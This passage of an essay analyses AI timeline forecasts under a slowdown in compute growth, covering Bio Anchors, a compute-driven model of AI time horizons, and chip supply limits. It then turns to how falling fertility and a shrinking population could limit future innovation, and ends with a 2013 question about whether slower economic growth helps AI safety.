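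*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating progress in algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would rise by 30% a year, but it has risen by about 200%. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and assumed somewhat slower progress than that. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

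*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* similarly corrected Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's to include AI's own contribution to research. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved the date when AI could do all economic work from 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of what AI could already do in 2024 brought it forward to late 2028.

Alexander judges Cotra's forecast to be about twenty years too late, but because AGI has not arrived, he is comparing it with what forecasters expect now. The measured growth rates, which are firmer evidence, show that she underestimated progress while spending was rising quickly, but not how fast algorithms would improve if spending stopped rising.

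*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the essay, says the compute required for AGI is the hard part to estimate. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimates.

### A model that ties algorithms to compute

Whitfill and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule for algorithms with one that depends on compute. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system with a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

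Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for research experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The time horizon depends on effective training compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Here F can be any smooth function. The efficiency of algorithms follows the research equation from the earlier section, with E in place of R.

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If g with a subscript stands for a growth rate, the first equation gives

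g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

In the long run, g_A is λ/β times g_E, as the research equation implies for steady growth. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g, so that

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is constant too, γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

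They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from other work on OpenAI. With these values, using ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also rises tenfold and algorithms have time to improve in response, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long.

The historical trends fit the model but cannot confirm it. When two quantities both grow exponentially, the data would look the same if something else drove one of them, as with Moore's and Wright's laws. The number of researchers also grew quickly in those years, but Whitfill and colleagues left it out because compute might be the main bottleneck and because this made the result simpler.

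### The test on Llama and Qwen

Part of the model was tested on two families of AI systems, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes systems of several sizes, trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a graph of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

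The 30 data points, which covered about four orders of magnitude in compute, came fairly close to this. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which is inefficient for the largest. Correcting for this raised the share to 95%.

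The time horizons were less certain. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of them from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They do not consider the results decisive.

The test also held algorithms fixed, which is a more basic limit. It supports the claim that more training compute lengthens time horizons at a steady rate, but it cannot show that algorithms would improve more slowly with less experimental compute. Most disagreement about a slowdown is over the second claim.

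### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on estimates of OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 and on the company's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029–30, and that computation would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028, then more slowly.

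If spending growth slows, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. Suppose growth slows to a third of its old rate. A milestone that was due one year after the slowdown began would arrive three years after it, which is two years late. One that was due four years after would arrive twelve years after, which is eight years late. Milestones due before the slowdown are not delayed.

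The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. When they added human researchers to the model and kept the number of researchers growing as before, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

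### If compute stopped growing altogether

In the model, progress would continue past the year compute stopped growing, because experiments on a fixed stock of computers would still lead to better algorithms. The proportional relation holds only once the growth of algorithms has settled.

If compute had been tripling every year, the earlier formula, 1/(λg), implies that the rate of improvement would halve in 11 months with λ = 1 and in about three years with λ = 0.3. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about AI compute, guessed with low confidence that the halving would take two or three years if companies stopped adding compute and staff. He reasoned partly that companies would learn to make better use of what they had.

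With the estimated values of γ and λ/β, five years of flat compute would make the time horizon 2.2 times as long if λ is 1, and about four times as long if λ is 0.3. Continued tripling of compute would have made it about 130 times as long. A slow response therefore reduces the slowdown in the first few years, but progress is still far less than it would have been with continued growth.

Flat spending would slow progress less than flat compute would, because chips keep getting cheaper. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, compute still grows by 40% a year on a constant budget. At that rate, compute takes a little over three times as long to double as it does when it triples annually, so in the long run time horizons would also take about three times as long to double.

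### What has changed since the forecast

Time horizons have risen faster than the baseline that Whitfill and colleagues used, which was METR's 2019 to 2025 trend of doubling every seven months. The October 2026 edition of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. By September 2026, the best systems had a time horizon of about three hours at 80% reliability and more than 16 hours at 50%, which is longer than METR's tasks could measure well.

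The table extends both trends from those levels, with no slowdown. It counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Milestone | Doublings still needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 3.4 | late 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 5.8 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| One-year tasks, 50% reliability | 7.0 | early 2029 | late 2030 |
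| One-year tasks, 80% reliability | 9.4 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

On the faster trend, AI systems would reach one-month tasks at both levels of reliability before or soon after compute growth slows, so most of the delays in the 2025 forecast would disappear for those tasks. A slowdown would still delay longer tasks. If compute growth fell to 37% of its old rate at the start of 2029, AI systems would reach one-year tasks at 80% reliability in 2031 instead of late 2029.

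The acceleration is also a problem for the model, because compute does not seem to have accelerated as much. *Import AI 459*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, puts US spending on AI compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending thus grew about 2.4-fold each year, and the capacity it bought grew roughly threefold or more. Compute was already growing about that fast when time horizons doubled every seven months.

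80,000 Hours attributes the faster progress to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. That fraction, like a technology's share of the economy, cannot exceed 100%, so this source of growth has largely run out. The doubling time could return to seven months even if compute kept growing at its present rate. It could also stay at four months if researchers find another method that works as well, and 80,000 Hours thinks they have found one every year or two.

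Expectations about compute have changed less. 80,000 Hours expects companies to at least triple the compute available for training each year until 2028, and thinks growth will probably slow after that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also projects a gradual slowdown. This roughly matches OpenAI's forecasts, the source of the 2025 projection.

### Why larger investments take longer

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly even if investors remained willing to pay. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but the largest projects require new power stations and chip factories, which take longer to build.

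| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

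As investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by four or five years, or about one year for each tenfold increase.

Long lead times matter because investors prefer to invest in stages. GATE, an economic model of automation, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once, but nobody will risk that much before seeing what smaller investments earn. If investors wait for the results of each stage before they pay for the next, every increase in lead time postpones all the later stages.

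Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035. Lead times would grow by less than two years over that range, so most of the five-year delay must come from the waits adding up.

Their estimate is rough. Near the end of the article they give eight months for each factor of ten instead of a year, and accept that it could be four. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved compute to them from other uses.

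A government could raise the level of spending at once, but this might not gain much time. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers spending $244 billion a year for three years, which it says would match NASA's share of the economy at the peak of Apollo. That would pay for a training run thousands of times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but only about two years earlier than otherwise, because private spending was already growing fast enough to reach the same level soon.

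### How much slower compute would grow

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the effect of a limit on funding. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of such a system rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post describes the 2028 cost as just about plausible, and the 2030 cost as plausible only if AI has become far more useful by then.

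If funding stopped growing, computing power would grow only as computation got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. That is nearly four times slower on a logarithmic scale. Computing power will have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until 2050.

One commenter expected a milder slowdown. He assumed that chip production would keep growing by 30% a year and performance per area of chip by 20%, for combined growth of 56% a year. 80,000 Hours gets a similar figure from the supply of chips. AI already uses about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. Once AI uses nearly all of it, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. The lithography machines for those factories come from one company, ASML, whose maximum output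 might allow growth of only 20% a year.

The last column applies the proportional relation from Whitfill and colleagues to the present doubling time of four months.

| Estimate | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | How much slower | New doubling time for time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.8 times | 15 months |
| Commenter on the post | 3.55-fold | 1.56-fold | 2.8 times | 11 months |
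| 80,000 Hours | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.7 times | 11 months |

Even a fourfold slowdown leaves compute growing much faster than the economy. The estimates also assume different causes for the slowdown. If money is the limit, cutting chipmakers' profit margins would help, because the same budget would buy more chips. The post estimates that removing these margins would save about three of the 22 years. Lower margins would not increase chip production if factories are the limit.

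The post turned out to be too pessimistic about reinforcement learning. In spring 2025 its author saw no public evidence that the method would keep improving with much more compute, or work far beyond competition mathematics and coding. By September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems designed to be too hard for AI for years. The case for slower growth in compute doesn't depend on this pessimism, but the post's suggestion that progress might then take decades partly did.

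### By 2030 or much later

80,000 Hours claims that we will probably either have AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. This is more careful than the common summary of these arguments, that AGI will arrive by about 2030 or much later. 80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a later date before 2036, and 30% for everything else. Spread evenly, that is about 10 percentage points a year until 2030 and five a year from then until 2036, as seen from today, so arrival in the early 2030s remains quite likely.

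A simple calculation gives a somewhat sharper fall. Suppose AGI needs between one and a trillion times today's effective compute, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year until the end of 2030, then each grow 1.5-fold a year. As seen from today, the annual chance of AGI is then about 8% until the end of 2030 and 3% afterwards. The cumulative chance is 32% by the end of 2030, 46% by 2035 and 61% by 2040. Without the slowdown, it would be 72% by 2035.

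How much later AGI arrives depends on how close developers are when growth slows.

| Extra effective compute needed at the end of 2030 | Arrival if growth continues | Arrival after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2031 | 2033 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 | 2039 |
| 1 million times | 2037 | 2048 |

"Much later" is therefore accurate only if AI is still several factors of ten short, since a near miss would mean a delay of two or three years. People who expect a long gap after 2030 need a further reason to think the remaining problems are much harder. 80,000 Hours gives one in its slowest scenario, in which AI becomes excellent at well-defined tasks but stays poor at long and messy ones, which developers cannot easily turn into training problems because nobody can quickly check the answers.

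The slowdown is also uncertain, because AI may earn enough to pay for its own growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI earns about $100 billion a year and that its revenue is growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion in under three years. Developers could then afford training systems that cost trillions of dollars, and could pay ASML and electricity suppliers to expand. But factories and power stations would still take years to build. If AI stops improving, revenue growth would probably slow too, leaving less money for the next stage of growth.

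### Could AI researchers replace growth in spending?

Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so in their model, millions of automated researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress. They note that their forecast holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more hardware.

The version with human researchers gives research labour about twice the weight of experimental compute, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the effective amount of research labour, counting both people and AI, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizons growing at the old rate.

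Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic suggest growth of that order in coding. 80,000 Hours reports that the employees estimated AI multiplied their coding output by 1.25 at first and, seven months later, by 4. The AI Futures Project gives a lower figure for coders at AI companies. It estimates that AI has doubled their productivity so far, and that the increase would be 20-fold in 2028 if the trend continued. That is about threefold growth a year, or fivefold with more staff.

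If AI helped this much with every part of research, time horizons would grow at about 90% of the old rate. But researchers also choose which questions to study, design experiments and interpret the results. If coding is half of their work and AI speeds up only that half, a 20-fold gain in coding makes them less than twice as productive overall. Time horizons would then grow at 54% of the old rate, compared with 48% if AI gave no further help.

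The latest evidence on the other half is mixed. OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human research intern, and in September 2026 it claimed that the model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. But these are the company's own claims, and mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. AI systems do worse on METR's tasks when the goal is unclear or the work needs a lot of context, though their results on these messier tasks are improving about as fast as on the others.

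Automated researchers also need chips, and a company can run three times as many researchers when its stock of chips triples. Slower spending growth therefore reduces the supply of automated researchers as well as the number of experiments. The calculation above probably also overstates the value of automated researchers because it ignores that scarce compute for experiments may limit research.

The forecast in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* assumes that compute growth slows from 2025 and that algorithmic progress slows by half as much, whereas Whitfill and colleagues slow both equally. It also assumes that AI then takes over a growing share of the research. AI can do all economic work by 2028 in the central scenario and by 2035 in the conservative one. These dates depend on a guess that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, a share that is hard to measure,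 according to the post.

Even a short delay in automation could matter, because the AI Futures Project forecasts a 20-fold gain in coding around 2028, about when growth in compute is expected to slow. If AI still needed ten times as much effective compute to do the rest of the research at that point, reaching that level would take nearly three years instead of one.

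## What a world that stops growing could still develop

Even if AI companies stopped raising their spending, the rest of the economy could keep growing. A technology's prospects are worse if the whole world economy stops growing, and worse still if it shrinks.

### Physical limits to growth

Growth at today's rates cannot continue for long on a historical timescale. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects several estimates of when it would have to stop. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computing performance kept doubling every two years, it would reach the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman put the limit at 600 years for any civilisation, even one that expands into space at the speed of light.

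The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold every century. In less than 350 years, meeting that demand would require covering all the Earth's land with solar panels, and within 1,350 years it would require the sun's entire output. Robin Hanson calculated that if the economy kept doubling every 15 years, then in about 3,000 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support as much economic activity as one person does today.

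Earlier predictions of limits often failed because people found ways around shortages. Vinding considers the physical limits to growth much more certain than those old assumptions about food and raw materials. He is less sure about limits to economic growth, because people might keep finding more value in the same atoms, for example by writing better software.

Growth that ended at these limits would leave society far richer than it is now. By the time solar panels covered all the land, energy use would be about 3,000 times today's level. If research budgets had grown as much and then stayed flat, the world would do about 3,000 years' worth of research at today's rate every year. Physical limits therefore give little reason to doubt that a technology will arrive, unless it needs nearly all the resources that physics allows.

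Growth could also end much earlier, with the world not much richer than today. Vinding points out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and grows by about 3% now, so the fastest growth in history may already be over.

### Fewer births

The most likely cause of an early end to growth is a shortage of people. A population stays constant in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. The worldwide figure is nearer 2.2 because more children die young in poor countries. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) estimate that global fertility has probably fallen below this replacement level.

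The world's population will keep growing for about 30 years anyway, because the large generations born two or three decades ago are now having children. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* compares two forecasts of the peak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 9 billion people around 2056, while the United Nations expects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

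Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a trend common to all of them from each country's own. The common trend peaked in 1978. The declines now come from national trends, which point downwards in 219 countries and are not levelling off in any. Fertility has fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, which the usual explanations do not account for. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

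Small changes in behaviour can have a large effect on average fertility because women have children in whole numbers. CHIP's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) gives the example of 100 women who have 1.8 children on average. If 11 more of them have no children, 13 more have only one, and large families become rarer, the average falls to 1.3, although about three quarters of the women have as many children as before.

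Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find no economic force that would push fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. Their best guess is that it will stay near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. They expect slow growth as a result, but add that AI could change all of this.

### How much innovation Hanson thinks is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a shrinking population would set a deadline for new technology. He says the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, and that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation in other ways without much success. If the population peaks in about 30 years and the economy then shrinks, innovation would shrink with it and practically stop, perhaps for centuries.

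To estimate how much innovation remains, he assumes that the economy keeps doubling every D years until the peak and then halves every H years forever (D here is a time, not a difficulty). A shrinking economy produces only a finite total, by the same arithmetic that limits a shrinking budget to R/d. Hanson asks how long a growing economy of the same initial size would take to produce that total. The answer is

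T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

With D = 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and H = 60, T is about 43 years. Including the 30 years before the peak, total innovation before the pause would equal what 73 more years of steady growth would have produced, although some of it would arrive much later than that.

In the last column of the table, innovation rises only with the square root of the economy's size. Hanson has suggested a similar relation for the number of researchers in a single field. The square-root relation doubles T, because innovation then falls more slowly as the economy shrinks.

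| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation left, Hanson's estimate | Innovation left, square-root version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth | 86 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth | 117 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth | 154 years' worth |

Hanson thinks his figures are slightly too high, because a real economy would slow before it shrank. He concludes that the world will see at most another century's worth of innovation, and perhaps only half that.

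Cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause, because machines could replace the missing workers. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to develop it in time, and in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he calls it an "off chance". He offers no calculation, and recent AI forecasts are much more optimistic. 80,000 Hours, for instance, roughly estimates a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036, about 20 years before even the early population peak.

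### Jones's shrinking population

Charles Jones, whose research equation appears throughout the models above, has worked out what it implies when the number of people falls. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, assumes that everyone has some chance of producing new ideas, so the population takes the place of research spending in the equation. If the population shrinks at a rate η, knowledge levels off at

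A* = A₀ · (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's level of knowledge and g is the rate at which it grows now. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

He sets both g and η to 1% a year. With β between 2 and 3, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, income per person levels off at only 60 to 90% above today's level. Even if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), it levels off at 170% above today's.

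Jones also gives 85 to 133 years as the time needed to cover half the distance to the final level, which is what his formula produces for a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years, so most of the remaining progress would come fairly soon.

A constant population, like a flat research budget, has no such ceiling. With λ = 1, a population that shrinks by 1% a year makes as much progress in its entire future as a constant one makes in 100 years. If β is 3, the constant population would double today's living standards after about 230 years and reach ten times today's level after more than 30,000 years.

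These numbers are averages for the whole economy, and some technologies could improve much more than living standards. For chip density, the earlier estimate of β was only about 0.19, and density had been doubling every two years. If the number of chip researchers fell by 1% a year from now on, density could still rise about 40,000-fold by the same formula, ignoring physical limits.

Jones finds it implausible that people in a shrinking population would keep getting richer because each inherits more machines and buildings. Equipment and buildings wear out by at least 3 to 5% a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less, so people would have to replace most of what they inherit.

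He also considers a government that can influence fertility. The economy can return to lasting growth if the government adopts the best policy early enough, but after too long a delay, even the best policy can leave the population shrinking.

### Growing, flat and shrinking worlds

Suppose a technology gets a constant share of a world economy that grows by 2% a year for the next 30 years. After that, the economy either keeps growing at 2%, stays flat or halves every 60 years. The table shows how long the technology takes to develop with λ = 1, depending on how much work it needs. In the last two columns, society raises this share tenfold in year 30.

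| Work needed, in years of present effort | Growing | Flat | Shrinking | Flat, ten times the share | Shrinking, ten times the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 years | 62 years | 70 years | 33 years | 33 years |
| 500 | 120 years | 282 years | never | 55 years | 60 years |
| 5,000 | 231 years | about 2,750 years | never | 302 years | never |

In a growing or flat world, any fixed goal that is physically possible is eventually reached, and a larger share only means reaching it sooner. In a shrinking world, total effort is limited, in this example to about 200 years of present effort, so a larger share can determine whether the technology ever arrives. Raising the share tenfold is enough for a technology that needs 500 years of present effort, but not for one that needs 5,000.

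When nobody knows how difficult a technology is, a shrinking world reduces the chance of developing it without ruling it out. In Hanson's middle case, a field that always gets the same share of the economy will do about seven times as much work in future as it has so far. In the earlier log-uniform example, where the technology might need up to 100 times the past effort, it would then have a 46% chance of ever arriving. Increasing the field's share tenfold at the population peak raises that chance to 90%.

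A small field could even avoid the decline for centuries by spreading the one-time gain from reallocation over that period. If the economy halves every 60 years, the field has to double its share of output every 60 years to keep its budget constant. A field that starts at 0.001%, roughly the share estimated for brain emulation in its widest sense, would take 600 years to reach 1%. AI, at around 0.1%, would take 200 years.

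The same increase is harder for research as a whole. If β is 3 and λ is 1, as in one of Jones's examples, doubling the share of people who do research would raise the final level of knowledge from 1.6 to 1.9 times today's, and a tenfold increase in the share would raise it to 3.1 times. Older societies may also be less willing to pay for research. Freedom Frequency, summarising an interview with Fernández-Villaverde, describes retired voters whose pensions and health care crowd out spending on schools and roads.

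Money alone might not keep a specialised field going either, because its equipment suppliers would have fewer other customers. Jones notes that in Paul Romer's model of growth, people stop doing research once the population is too small, because new products no longer earn enough to justify it. He also mentions Tasmania, whose isolated inhabitants lost technologies over thousands of years. However, the economist who drew attention to this case doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole.

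### Does innovation have to shrink with the economy?

Hanson's estimate assumes that innovation falls in proportion to the economy, and that the economy falls roughly with the population. The best evidence against the second assumption comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020. For each fewer birth per 100 people, a country's output per working-age adult rose by about 27% more. Its total output was no lower, even though it had fewer people.

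Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers led companies to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates registered more labour-saving patents, and their productivity grew faster. More schooling and more women in paid work did not explain the pattern.

There are reasons to doubt that this would protect a shrinking world. The estimate for total output is too imprecise to rule out effects of about 25% in either direction. Most of the countries had slower population growth rather than long declines. They could also adopt technology invented elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

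The results for the Second World War raise a further doubt. Military deaths, which removed mostly young workers, were associated with higher output per worker later, while total war deaths were associated with lower output per worker. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the gains came from a shortage of young people, not from a smaller population. If so, the benefit might fade if the world's population keeps shrinking, because the average age of a population that declines at a steady rate eventually stops rising.

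Japan is a similar case. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) shows that Japan has done well in output per working-age adult. Between 1998 and 2019 this measure rose by 31.9% in Japan and 29.5% in the United States, according to figures reproduced in Edward Conard's database of economic research. An ageing country can keep up with technology, but Japan's record does not show how much new technology the world would produce if every country were like Japan.

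A reader of Hanson's essay objected that innovation has mostly led to population growth, rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from a tenth of the people. A smaller improvement in how researchers are used would be enough to offset the decline for a while. If the number of researchers halves every 60 years, each one needs to become only 1.2% more productive every year to keep total research output constant.

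Machines could provide that increase. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones explains that people can keep using what the economy produces to build more equipment, but not more workers. Tasks that only people can do would still limit growth, but partial automation could offset a decline of about 1% a year long before AI could run the research by itself.

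### How far ahead fertility forecasts can reach

Population forecasts for the next few decades are fairly reliable because many of the people they cover are already alive. Even so, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Population Estimates Vary but Trends Are Clear* (2023) projects 10.2 billion people by 2060, over a billion more than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to reach at its peak.

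Recent births support the lower forecast. In 2024, 33 of 37 countries with good records registered fewer births than the UN had predicted. But Pielke notes in *birth dearth or baby boom* that IIASA, a research institute in Austria, has raised its estimates for 2100 since 2013, while the UN has lowered its own.

Forecasts for a century or more depend mainly on assumptions. Samuele Lo Piano and colleagues, whose study Conard also summarises, ran several standard population models with many plausible choices of method. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 6 to 14 billion people, and the choice of model explained nearly all of the spread. Hanson's calculation depends on fertility staying low long after 2050, since more than half of the innovation in his middle case comes after the peak.

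Groups with many children could reverse the population decline. Jones cites ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose the world's population peaks at 9 billion, and 10 million of those people belong to groups that double every 30 years while the rest of the population halves every 60. The total falls to about 1.8 billion after 180 years and returns to 9 billion after just under 300.

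This would change "never" in the table to a delay of several centuries, if the new majority wanted the technology. Hanson expects such a recovery, but he thinks the groups behind it will be insular and resist innovation. Their children might also leave or have smaller families, as most people's descendants have done so far.

### Whether slower growth could be useful

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower growth might improve the chances of developing AI safely. He used "Friendly AI" (FAI) to mean AI that reliably has good goals, and he expected a race between researchers trying to build it and others building powerful AI without that guarantee.

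Yudkowsky thought more of the work on AI safety had to be done in sequence, because it needed more insights that build on one another. Powerful AI without safety guarantees seemed easier to assemble from many separate pieces and more computing power. Economic growth pays for both kinds of work, but it speeds up the work on unsafe AI more. He therefore preferred a world where dangerous AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

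Suppose powerful AI would take 100 years to develop at today's level of effort, and its budget grows with the economy. It arrives after 40 years if the economy grows by 4% a year, and after 69 if it grows by 1%. If safety research takes 50 years no matter how much effort goes into it, it finishes before powerful AI arrives only in the slower economy. But if both kinds of work depended on cumulative effort in the same way, slower growth would delay both and leave their order unchanged.

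Yudkowsky anticipated the objections that a richer world has more money for safety research and more gifted people to do it. He replied that it also has more of both for AI research in general. He added that deliberately slowing the economy would probably have very small effects and could be risky.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that because research is such a small part of the economy, the cause of a slowdown could matter more than the slowdown itself. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would reduce growth while greatly increasing spending on military technology. Another commenter thought that high growth in a peaceful world would be safer, since companies are more likely than a country at war to be satisfied with limited AI systems. On this view, asking about growth with everything else held constant makes little sense, because nothing changes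 growth alone.

The link between economic growth and AI has also weakened since 2013 because AI's budget has risen mostly through a growing share of the economy. After ten years, an economy that grows by 4% a year is about a third larger than one that grows by 1%. AI spending that rises 2.4-fold a year, as it did recently in the United States, grows by a third in about four months. Slower economic growth would delay AI much more if the industry's share of the economy had already stopped rising.

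Hanson, by contrast, worries that if the economy is going to shrink, policies that slow AI will make it harder to reach human-level AI before innovation stops. This matters only if human-level AI is still decades away, because otherwise a delay of a few years would end long before the population peaks.
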